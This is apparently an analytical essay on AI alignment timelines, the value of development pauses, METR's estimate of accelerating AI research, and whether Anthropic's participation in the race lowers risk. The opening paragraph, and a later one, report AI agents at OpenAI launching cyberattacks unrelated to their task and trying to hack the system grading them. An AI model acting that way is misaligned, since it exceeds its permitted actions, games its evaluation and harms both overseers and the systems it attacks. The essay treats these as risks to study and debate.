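Some of that evidence is alarming. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. One reason for optimism is that researchers now have a real failure to study while the damage is still small. But one of the world's leading AI companies failed to prevent it, in systems much weaker than TAI. We can't infer from the incident how long a general remedy will take.

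Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), even allowing for what he calls AI companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

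The two men's disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A year or two might cut the risk from 40% to 15%, a great reduction that would still leave a risk almost nobody would accept in an aeroplane. Getting from 15% to 1% might take another decade. But they also disagree on substance. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. He doesn't estimate how long it would take to reduce the risks that far.

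How long alignment takes will depend partly on whether researchers can tell an aligned AI from one that merely behaves well in tests. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help, and Anthropic already uses it when testing models before release. But fully explaining how a large model works has proved difficult, and some researchers have turned to more practical work that may help sooner. This shift is sensible if transformative AI may be only a few years away, though it leaves less effort for a slow, thorough science of AI minds.

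### How soon might TAI arrive?

In late 2026, many forecasters brought their dates for very powerful AI sharply forward. The main cause was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Faster growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

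This estimate warrants caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. However, METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too.

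A doubling implies that AI is helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress in AI comes from using more computing power and from using it more efficiently. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 times.
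2. Better efficiency comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the researchers' work. The work must then go 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. This brings the figure to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the required speed-up. But the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if computing power for experiments matters more than researchers' work, the required speed-up is even larger, and the reported figure would look too low.

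The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly opinion moved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely changed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026). After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is closer to TAI as defined here, will exist before 2028.

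They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas are worth trying, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gives late 2027, and extending the staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if it is made to match the current acceleration. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

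Several others have reached similar views. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year on the current path.

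These forecasts are less independent than they look, because the AI Futures Project, Jurkovic and Patel all rely on METR's assessment. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, or if the acceleration does not continue, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, giving a median date of 2040 in a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He mainly doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement makes the next one easier, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If progress instead needs many more chips and much more real-world data, it can't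 go much faster than people can build factories and collect that data.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from comparing different milestones, because automating AI research is a smaller achievement than automating all work. Erdil still sees a substantial chance of very powerful AI before 2030, which is one reason he and Kokotajlo agreed, to Patel's surprise, that the world urgently needs a plan.

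Recent experience does not support expectations of slow progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated progress, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated it by more. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months' time tended to take between six and 18 months. This record is short, and Erdil could still be right about the later stages, but it would be a mistake to dismiss a date in 2028 simply because bold predictions about technology usually fail.

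### Could the same speed-up shorten alignment?

If AI lets a researcher do ten days' work in one, it could shorten even research that hiring more people couldn't speed up. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is like the researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, not like gaining nine colleagues. If alignment research sped up this much, one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take two and a half years.

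AI probably wouldn't speed up all alignment work, and the parts that stay slow would soon take up most of the time. Suppose a fifth of a 25-year effort goes on things AI can't hurry, such as waiting for experiments to finish or for people to understand and agree on the results. A tenfold speedup would cut the other 20 years to two, but the total would still be seven.

A more basic doubt is whether AI can do this kind of research well. A company can measure whether a new training method works, which gives its staff and models something to aim at. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of how to align superintelligence. Arnold worries that AI assistants already nudge people towards problems AI is good at solving, and so towards easier versions of alignment that don't help much. A misaligned assistant could also give bad advice, and the AI Futures Project thinks companies are not on track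 to align a superhuman AI researcher.

The help would also arrive late. Suppose TAI is three years away and AI assistants strong enough to speed up alignment research appear only for the last year. Here is how many years' worth of serial research would fit in before TAI:

| Speed-up from assistants | No pause | Two-year pause once they appear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Twofold | 4 | 8 |
| Tenfold | 12 | 32 |

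A two-year pause would be long enough even for Arnold's 30 years of serial research if the speed-up were tenfold, but would fall short of his lower figure of ten years if it were twofold. The size of the speed-up may be the most important thing to find out about alignment research, because it determines whether Amodei's year or two is a serious remedy or a token one. The pause would also have to come after the assistants appeared, because two years of delay before then would add only two years' worth of work.

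### What a pause would do for readiness

Suppose TAI is three years away and alignment has a 50% chance of taking up to 3 years, a 15% chance of taking 3 to 5, a 20% chance of taking 5 to 13, and a 15% chance of taking 13 to 33. These are calendar years and already account for any help from AI. Suppose also that alignment research continues at the same pace during a pause.

Without a pause, researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time. A two-year pause delays TAI until five years from now and raises the chance to 65%. A ten-year pause raises it to 85%, and a 30-year pause to 100%. The last 15 percentage points come from worlds in which alignment takes 13 to 33 years, so only a pause of between 10 and 30 years would be enough. These include the worlds Arnold has in mind.

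We can instead use something like Hatfield-Dodds's figure, giving the last group a 5% chance and the first a 60% chance. The table shows the results, along with two other variations.

| Chance that alignment needs 0–3 / 3–5 / 5–13 / 13–33 years | No pause | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 15 / 20 / 15% | 50% | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| 60 / 15 / 20 / 5% | 60% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
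| 50 / 15 / 30 / 5% | 50% | 65% | 95% | 100% |
| 30 / 35 / 20 / 15% | 30% | 65% | 85% | 100% |

Extending the pause from 10 years to 30 raises the chance of being ready by 15 points on the first set of numbers but by only 5 on the second. The size of the gain depends on the chance of a very long wait, the tail of the distribution, and has little to do with the median time to alignment. The first and third rows have the same median, three years, yet the extra 20 years add three times as much in the first. The fourth row has a median of about four years, and the extra 20 years add exactly as much as in the first.

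Someone can believe that alignment will probably take three years and still support preparing for a 30-year pause, just as a homeowner who expects no fire can still buy insurance. Expecting to solve alignment in time therefore doesn't answer the argument for a long pause. But supporters of a long pause have to defend an estimate of the chance that alignment takes decades, and unlikely outcomes are the hardest part of any forecast to check. If the chance that alignment takes between 10 and 30 years is 2%, a 30-year pause is only two percentage points more likely to be long enough than a 10-year pause.

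The benefit of a short pause does not depend on the tail in this way. In the first three rows, a two-year pause raises the chance of being ready by 7.5 points a year. Between the tenth year and the thirtieth, each year adds only 0.75 points in the first row and 0.25 in the second and third. If being ready cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 points, as assumed earlier, each year of the two-year pause reduces that risk by 4.5 points, and each year after the tenth in a 30-year pause reduces it by 0.45 or 0.15. Arnold and Hatfield-Dodds could therefore agree about a two-year pause even if they disagreed completely about a 30-year one.

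If people could tell when alignment was solved, they could pause until then without fixing the length in advance. On the first set of numbers, taking the middle of each range, there would be no pause in half of cases, and the average pause would last a little over four years. Three of those four years come from the 15% of cases with the longest wait. If the probability of those cases were 5% instead, the average would fall to about two years and four months. But there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that alignment is solved, and companies that want to resume will be tempted to declare it solved too soon. The calculation also assumes that the pause would hold and that researchers would use the time well.

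### If TAI is further away

If TAI is instead 14 years away, in 2040, and the chances in the first row still hold, researchers would have an 86% chance of being ready without any pause. A two-year pause would add only 1.5 percentage points, a tenth of what it adds when TAI is three years away. There would also be time to learn more before deciding whether to pause.

But few people are certain that TAI is so far off. Someone who saw a 20% chance of TAI arriving in three years and an 80% chance of it arriving in 14 would expect a two-year pause to add about 4 points. About 70% of that gain would come from the three-year scenario. Long timelines weaken the case for pausing now, but a modest chance of short ones restores much of that case.

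The 86% may also be too high. It assumes that alignment takes just as long when AI develops slowly, but if TAI doesn't arrive until 2040 because AI is poor at research, AI will also be less help with alignment. If TAI comes soon because AI is good at research, AI can help more with alignment. The time to TAI and the time to solve alignment may therefore both be short or both be long, so a late date for TAI adds less safety than the simple calculation implies.

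Even if TAI is near, a pause might do more good next year than today. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that researchers learn more from stronger models, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks some of the necessary work needs models that nobody has built yet. A pause before those models existed could not shorten that work. Soares doubts that people who wait will have much time left, because by then several companies would be about to build TAI, the main ideas would probably be public or stolen, and someone would persuade themselves it was fine to carry on.

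Waiting to pause also requires noticing when to stop, and recent warnings came late. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration rate the group inferred from METR's assessment in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic concludes that in many futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment during a rapid take-off, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

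## Does a careful developer lower the risk by taking part?

Even if TAI is likely to arrive before alignment, a developer that stays out may not give the world any more time. The objection is that others will build TAI anyway, so it is better to have a careful developer among them. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic gave a similar reason, and we can test it against the company's record since then.

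### What "anyway" has to mean

Even if others are certain to build TAI eventually, they might build it later or less recklessly with one fewer competitor. So the objection holds only if rivals would build TAI about as soon, and about as dangerously, if the careful developer stayed out.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, describes a history in which acting on the objection helped make it true. In Ellen's account, Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each time, the founders may have been right that they were more careful than the company they distrusted. But the field went from one leading developer to three, and each new company gave the next founders another rival to worry about.

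Someone might also argue that a company should follow the policy it would want every company to follow, and nobody wants every company to race. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, rejects this as a reason for Anthropic to shut down alone. He says some competitors would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint could not be part of a policy they share. He is probably right about those competitors, but even they go faster when other companies publish useful methods and draw investors into the field.

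### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and use market pressure to spread them, not that it should hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can use. Its good practices attract talented staff, so competitors have to match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public and governments oversee the industry, and it argues for new laws.

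His most detailed example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. In his experience, customers and the media have sometimes had a similar effect.

If rivals copy Anthropic's good practice, that could matter more than Anthropic's own chance of building TAI first. In the earlier example where alignment is tractable, the lost time adds 1.5 percentage points of risk. Rivals build TAI first three times out of four, so they would have to copy enough good practice to cut their own risk from 30% to 28% to offset this. A company could plausibly cause that modest an improvement.

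A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but, as Amodei admits, it also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that this race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind. A careful developer might therefore do best by staying close to the frontier without advancing it, which would keep much of its influence while speeding up the field less.

Anthropic once had roughly this policy. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a company that was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. More recently, according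 to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies from an AI safety perspective, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

### What have rivals copied?

The clearest candidate for a practice that other companies copied from a careful developer is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do about them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* shows that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now have safety frameworks too. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for this. But other people were promoting the idea at the time, including Paul Christiano, who had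 just become a trustee of Anthropic and also wanted regulation. Companies facing nervous governments might well have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

The frameworks can also lower standards. GovAI found that all six companies indicate they consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. This is reasonable for a single decision. If a careless company has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model adds less danger than the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

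A different safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, spread even more widely. Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published it in 2017. People compare a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Companies use it to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, which also made the chatbots much easier to sell. Ellen argues that any company with a popular chatbot would have made similar improvements, because customers and regulators would have demanded them. The founders did this work before Anthropic existed, so it is not evidence about the company itself. It does show that rivals are keenest to copy a safety method when it also improves the product, which is when they most likely would have developed something similar themselves.

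The claim that Anthropic made a difference is more believable for practices that require a sacrifice. The company has let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of employees, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for this, for delaying its next large training run and for moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But other companies may not adopt the recommended steps, and nobody can yet say which of these practices rivals will copy.

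Other companies can also go first. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, and information about how the underlying models are related, which frontier developers normally guard closely. Zarkesh considers this an important step towards a shared way of pacing development, because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. OpenAI may also believe that limits based on such figures would suit it. Either way, Anthropic's rivals can improve without pressure from Anthropic.

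Amodei has seen the recruitment effect many times, but he does not name the practices or say what the other companies changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out a possible flaw. A candidate who wants to seem a good fit at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring much about it, which gives other companies a false idea of what recruits want. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

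Amodei's account leaves out a downside of recruitment. A safety-minded researcher who joins Anthropic is not working at OpenAI, Google or a government institute. If Anthropic attracts most of these people, its competitors may be left with staff who care less about safety, just when they are supposed to be learning from its example. Carlsmith counts this concentration of talent among the reasons the company might do net harm.

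### Does it lead to better laws?

Politicians will listen to a successful company when they usually wouldn't listen to a small research institute. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically risky for the company. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists this first among the choices he says made the public safer and cost Anthropic money.

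The rest of the record is mixed. Ellen complained that Anthropic lobbied against parts of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. A defender of the company replied that the strong version had no chance of becoming law, that Anthropic's amendments would have weakened it but given it some chance, and that the governor vetoed it anyway. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing.

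Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything it wanted in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Critics may have changed the company's mind, which would be a good sign. But the same access that helped Anthropic promote SB 53 also let it circulate the draft. Political influence lowers the risk only if the company uses it for stricter laws than legislators would otherwise pass.

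### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders begins with their earlier work at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. Ellen calls him and his colleagues "moderate accelerationists", people who cared about safety but repeatedly chose to make AI more powerful sooner. The case relies heavily on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao.

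1. Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, partly so that his team could test safety methods on it. This gave them a safety reason to build larger models.
2. In 2019 OpenAI showed an improved GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the one important doubter at Microsoft about investing in the company. It impressed him enough for the deal to go ahead.
3. Microsoft supplied 10,000 advanced chips. Other researchers then thought of a few dozen as a lot, and some at OpenAI wanted to grow more gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all of them for GPT-3.
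4. His group published research on how models improve with more data, computing power and size, and then described GPT-3 itself. Researchers at Google and Meta used its success to ask their managers for similar resources.

Amodei wanted to go fast so that OpenAI could get ahead and then take time over safety before releasing anything. Instead, OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and thinks Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

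This is good evidence that people who care about safety can speed up AI while trying to make it safer. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because the founders would have done all of it even if they had never started the company. Hao also writes that executives at Google and Meta did not fully commit to huge language models until after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei's group had left OpenAI by then.

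Anthropic was more restrained than OpenAI in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year, and the AI boom began without Anthropic. The episode supports the claim that other developers will go ahead even if one holds back, but it also shows how little one company can achieve by waiting a few months.

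The restraint did not last. In 2023 Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the best available at the time. It later offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could then. It also offered a model that programmers preferred for large projects and an early agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these greatly advanced the state of the art, but thinks they made the competition fiercer.

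By 2026 Anthropic was plainly racing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's doubled pace of development with Amodei's appeals to slow down. Calvin's list includes a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, but business on that scale still brings TAI closer.

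It is hard to say how much closer Anthropic has brought TAI, because we can't infer from its doubled pace when someone else would have built the same systems. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to end up with a lead of less than a month. If its rivals are that close behind, removing Anthropic from the race at the last moment would directly delay TAI by less than a month. Most of the acceleration would have to come from Anthropic's indirect effects on investment and its rivals' behaviour.

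Zarkesh thinks those indirect effects are large, and writes in the letter that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, partly by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. This testimony deserves weight because Zarkesh has worked at Anthropic and has since spoken to many people at other developers. But Zarkesh does not estimate the acceleration in months, and OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to automate research with or without Anthropic.

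### Compared with which world?

Critics can make Anthropic look bad by listing everything it has done to advance AI and ignoring what would have happened without it. One forum commenter argues that the likely alternative was a frontier led by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commenter doubts that those two would have cooperated as closely with Britain's AI Security Institute, done as much research on models that scientists deliberately train to misbehave, or held back a powerful model while others prepared for its dangers, but is still unsure whether Anthropic has done good overall.

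Comparing the world with Anthropic to the world without it is the right test, but the company's defenders can also get it wrong if they remove Anthropic and assume everything else stays the same. Its thousands of employees would be doing something else, and some might be making OpenAI safer or advising governments. OpenAI and Google might also have raced less hard if each had faced one competitor instead of two. Carlsmith feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that we must also consider what its staff would be doing instead.

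If Anthropic's strategy of a race to the top succeeds, other developers will become almost as careful as Anthropic. It will then matter less which developer builds TAI first, so Anthropic will have less reason to stay in front. Zarkesh suspects that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds.

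### Four verdicts

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. He believes that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks that nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would allow any of these companies to try, and that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify building it.

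He joined Anthropic because he thought he could help design Claude's character, and because he expects the company to do more good than harm. A frontier developer can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, share credible evidence of danger, show how to test for it and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its contribution to the race. But he is less sure of this than he would like, and he is wary of relying on the company to do good when that would badly damage its business. He can also imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and devote itself to advocacy or published alignment research.

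An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities also expects to reduce the risk, but sees about a 25% chance that the work is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world". Someone can consistently hold this view and do the job. With a 75% chance of doing good and a 25% chance of doing harm, the work is worthwhile on average if the harm would be less than three times as large as the good. But the employee describes the possible harm as immense, and someone who expects only a small benefit if the work goes well should stop.

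A critic in a forum discussion gave a median guess that Anthropic does 75% as much harm per dollar it spends as an average AI company. The critic thinks a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a little less likely to kill everyone, but that the company makes things worse by adding competition. The critic also sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic is the worst AI company, because its concern for safety might reassure people and prevent good regulation.

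If those scores describe only what the money does directly, a dollar spent by Anthropic helps when it replaces a dollar spent by an average rival and harms when it adds to the total. By the critic's scores, then, Anthropic does more good than harm only if each extra dollar it spends takes more than 75 cents away from its rivals. But investors have put more money into AI companies as competition has grown, so Anthropic is unlikely to have displaced nearly that much.

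Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because of doubts that the world was better off with the company in it, and now finds its net impact hard to justify. Carlsmith acknowledges that working at Anthropic may distort his views, and Zarkesh saw the full extent of a similar bias only after leaving. Anthropic's staff depend on the company for their income, friends and reputation, and many own shares in it. Former employees and campaigners against the company also have a personal stake in being right. Insiders' views are most informative when they go against the insiders' own interests, as when Carlsmith says that his new employer has no adequate plan.

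### Should safety researchers work there?

A person can do good at a company that does harm, so whether someone should work at Anthropic is a separate question from whether Anthropic should exist. Whether someone should work there also depends on the job, because capabilities work makes models more powerful, while safety work is supposed to make them safer or reveal their dangers.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Ellen argues that even safety researchers should stay away from AGI labs. Their methods help companies sell more useful products, and their discoveries about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Managers under commercial pressure can move safety researchers to other work. Employing respected safety researchers also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. 80,000 Hours, which advises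 people on using their careers to do good, replied that working at a frontier developer can be the best step for some people, even in a role outside safety.

A commenter applied the argument that others will build AI anyway to individual jobs, saying that if you refuse one, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it. If so, taking a capabilities job speeds up AI only a little, since your replacement would have done nearly as well, and your concern about safety may influence colleagues. But by the same reasoning, a safety researcher who is easy to replace adds little safety, and a capabilities researcher whom nobody could replace does speed up AI.

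Some safety research is hard to do outside a frontier AI company. One researcher estimates that the most promising experiments take tens of millions of dollars of rented computing power per attempt, which few outside organisations can afford. Insiders may also notice a danger early and warn the public. One critic doubts that a new employee would get the chance, because companies share their most sensitive information with senior staff, and a whistleblower can usually act only once.

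After the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026, some people argued that safety researchers should leave AI companies because, by preventing small accidents, they might be preventing the warnings that would persuade governments to impose a pause. The head of a programme that trains safety researchers, many of whom go on to work at these companies, replied that the next accident might kill people, and that accidents at less careful companies will provide warnings anyway. A pause would also need experienced researchers to make use of it. A member of OpenAI's alignment team added that people who make things worse now in order to make them better later usually don't achieve the improvement.

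The argument for leaving is stronger when the work only hides a problem. If a researcher trains a model to stop saying alarming things while its underlying tendencies stay the same, the product sells better and the public learns less. Keeping secure records of what models do, or getting outside evaluators better access, probably does little harm. A researcher deciding whether to stay could ask whether the company would pay for the work even if it cared only about profit. If so, the researcher is probably adding little, and may be helping the company go faster.

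Safety staff might achieve more by threatening to leave together unless their employer backs a treaty or accepts stricter oversight. They would have to do it soon, because once AI can do most of their work, the company will have less reason to care whether they stay.

### Where care makes a difference

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if AI's problems are difficult but its approach can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In the first case, better tests, stronger safeguards and more patience could prevent a catastrophe, and rivals that copied them would become safer too. The fact that others will build transformative AI anyway is then a strong objection to staying out, but the careful developer still has to show that it spreads good practice faster than it pushes rivals to hurry.

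If no developer could align TAI in time, the objection is weak. Rivals might copy all of Anthropic's tests and still build unsafe systems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worthwhile if even the top is nowhere near safe enough. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be moral to build such a technology on the grounds that others would do it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who tries has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. If alignment can't be achieved in time, a careful developer can lower the risk only by helping to bring about a pause or by refusing to build the dangerous system.

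## What if the developer would stop before building transformative AI?

A developer might hope to escape these objections by planning to study the strongest models, publish what it learns about safety, and halt before building TAI if nobody has solved alignment. Anthropic described a plan like this in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In a pessimistic scenario, where no known method can make very capable AI safe, the company would need to gather evidence of this and warn others. If the outlook was slightly less bleak, it might instead push for a halt to AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Anthropic added that signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume it could be in one until it had good evidence otherwise.

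### The sum without a finished system

For a developer that is certain to stop, *p* is zero and the benefit of its greater care disappears from the earlier formula. But the developer has still brought TAI forward, put pressure on its rivals and made a long joint pause a little less likely. The table shows how entry changes the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, using the same inputs as before:

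| What the entrant does | A: alignment tractable | B: alignment decades away, TAI near | C: both decades away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds TAI if it can | −2.6 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Stops, and nobody else changes course | +0.9 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| Stops publicly, for a net gain of 5 points in the chance of a long pause | −0.5 | −2.3 | +1.5 |

In case A, entry would then do more harm than good, because most of its benefit came from the chance that the careful developer would win. The benefits could equal the harms if rivals copied enough of the developer's safety work to cut their own risk by 2.9 points instead of 2. In case B, rivals would have no useful safety work to copy.

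In case B (the second row), a developer that enters and then quietly stops does more harm than one that carries on, by about 0.75 points, which counts against the view that stopping is always the responsible choice. A rival builds TAI instead, slightly less carefully, and the rivals that cut corners to keep up with the developer now always win.

This assumes that the rival finishes on the same date either way. If the developer's exit delays TAI, the delay makes up for some of the loss, depending on how much the extra time is worth. If each extra year is worth half a point, as in case B, the exit would have to delay TAI by a year and a half to make up the 0.75 points. If the last months before TAI are worth 2 points each, as in Gan's model of the final stretch, a delay of less than two weeks would be enough.

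### Would anyone follow?

A developer that stops can do much more good if it persuades others to stop too. In case B, for its entry into the race to do as much good as harm, the developer has to raise the chance of a long joint pause by about 1.8 percentage points overall. Since joining the race lowered that chance by 2 points, the halt itself has to raise it by about 3.8. In case C, the overall increase would have to be 10 points, because the developer has wasted a year that researchers could have used.

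Nobody knows whether one company's halt could have an effect that large. GovAI thought that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled serious danger and might have spurred others to act. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is more doubtful. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he said that too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said these people would be delighted if Anthropic left, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win.

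The events of late November 2026 offer a little mixed evidence. On the day Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, the heads of OpenAI published an essay proposing limits on how smart superintelligence can get, Lotz reported. But they had already endorsed a slower pace in September, so the delay may not have influenced them. A day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

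A developer can also call for a pause without stopping its own work. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow down, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported. A company that gives up its income to make the same point is probably more convincing. But people are unlikely to notice unless the company was near the frontier, and getting there speeds up the race. If the company brought TAI forward by two years instead of six months, the break-even gain in case B would rise from 1.8 points to 2.9.

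### When would it stop?

Amodei promises to stop only if the company no longer believes it can build AI safely. Taken literally, this condition might never be met in case B, because someone who thinks alignment will take thirty years still believes that safe AI is eventually possible. A more useful promise would be to stop if the company expected to reach TAI before it knew how to make it safe. Amodei may mean something like this, but he names no test or deadline.

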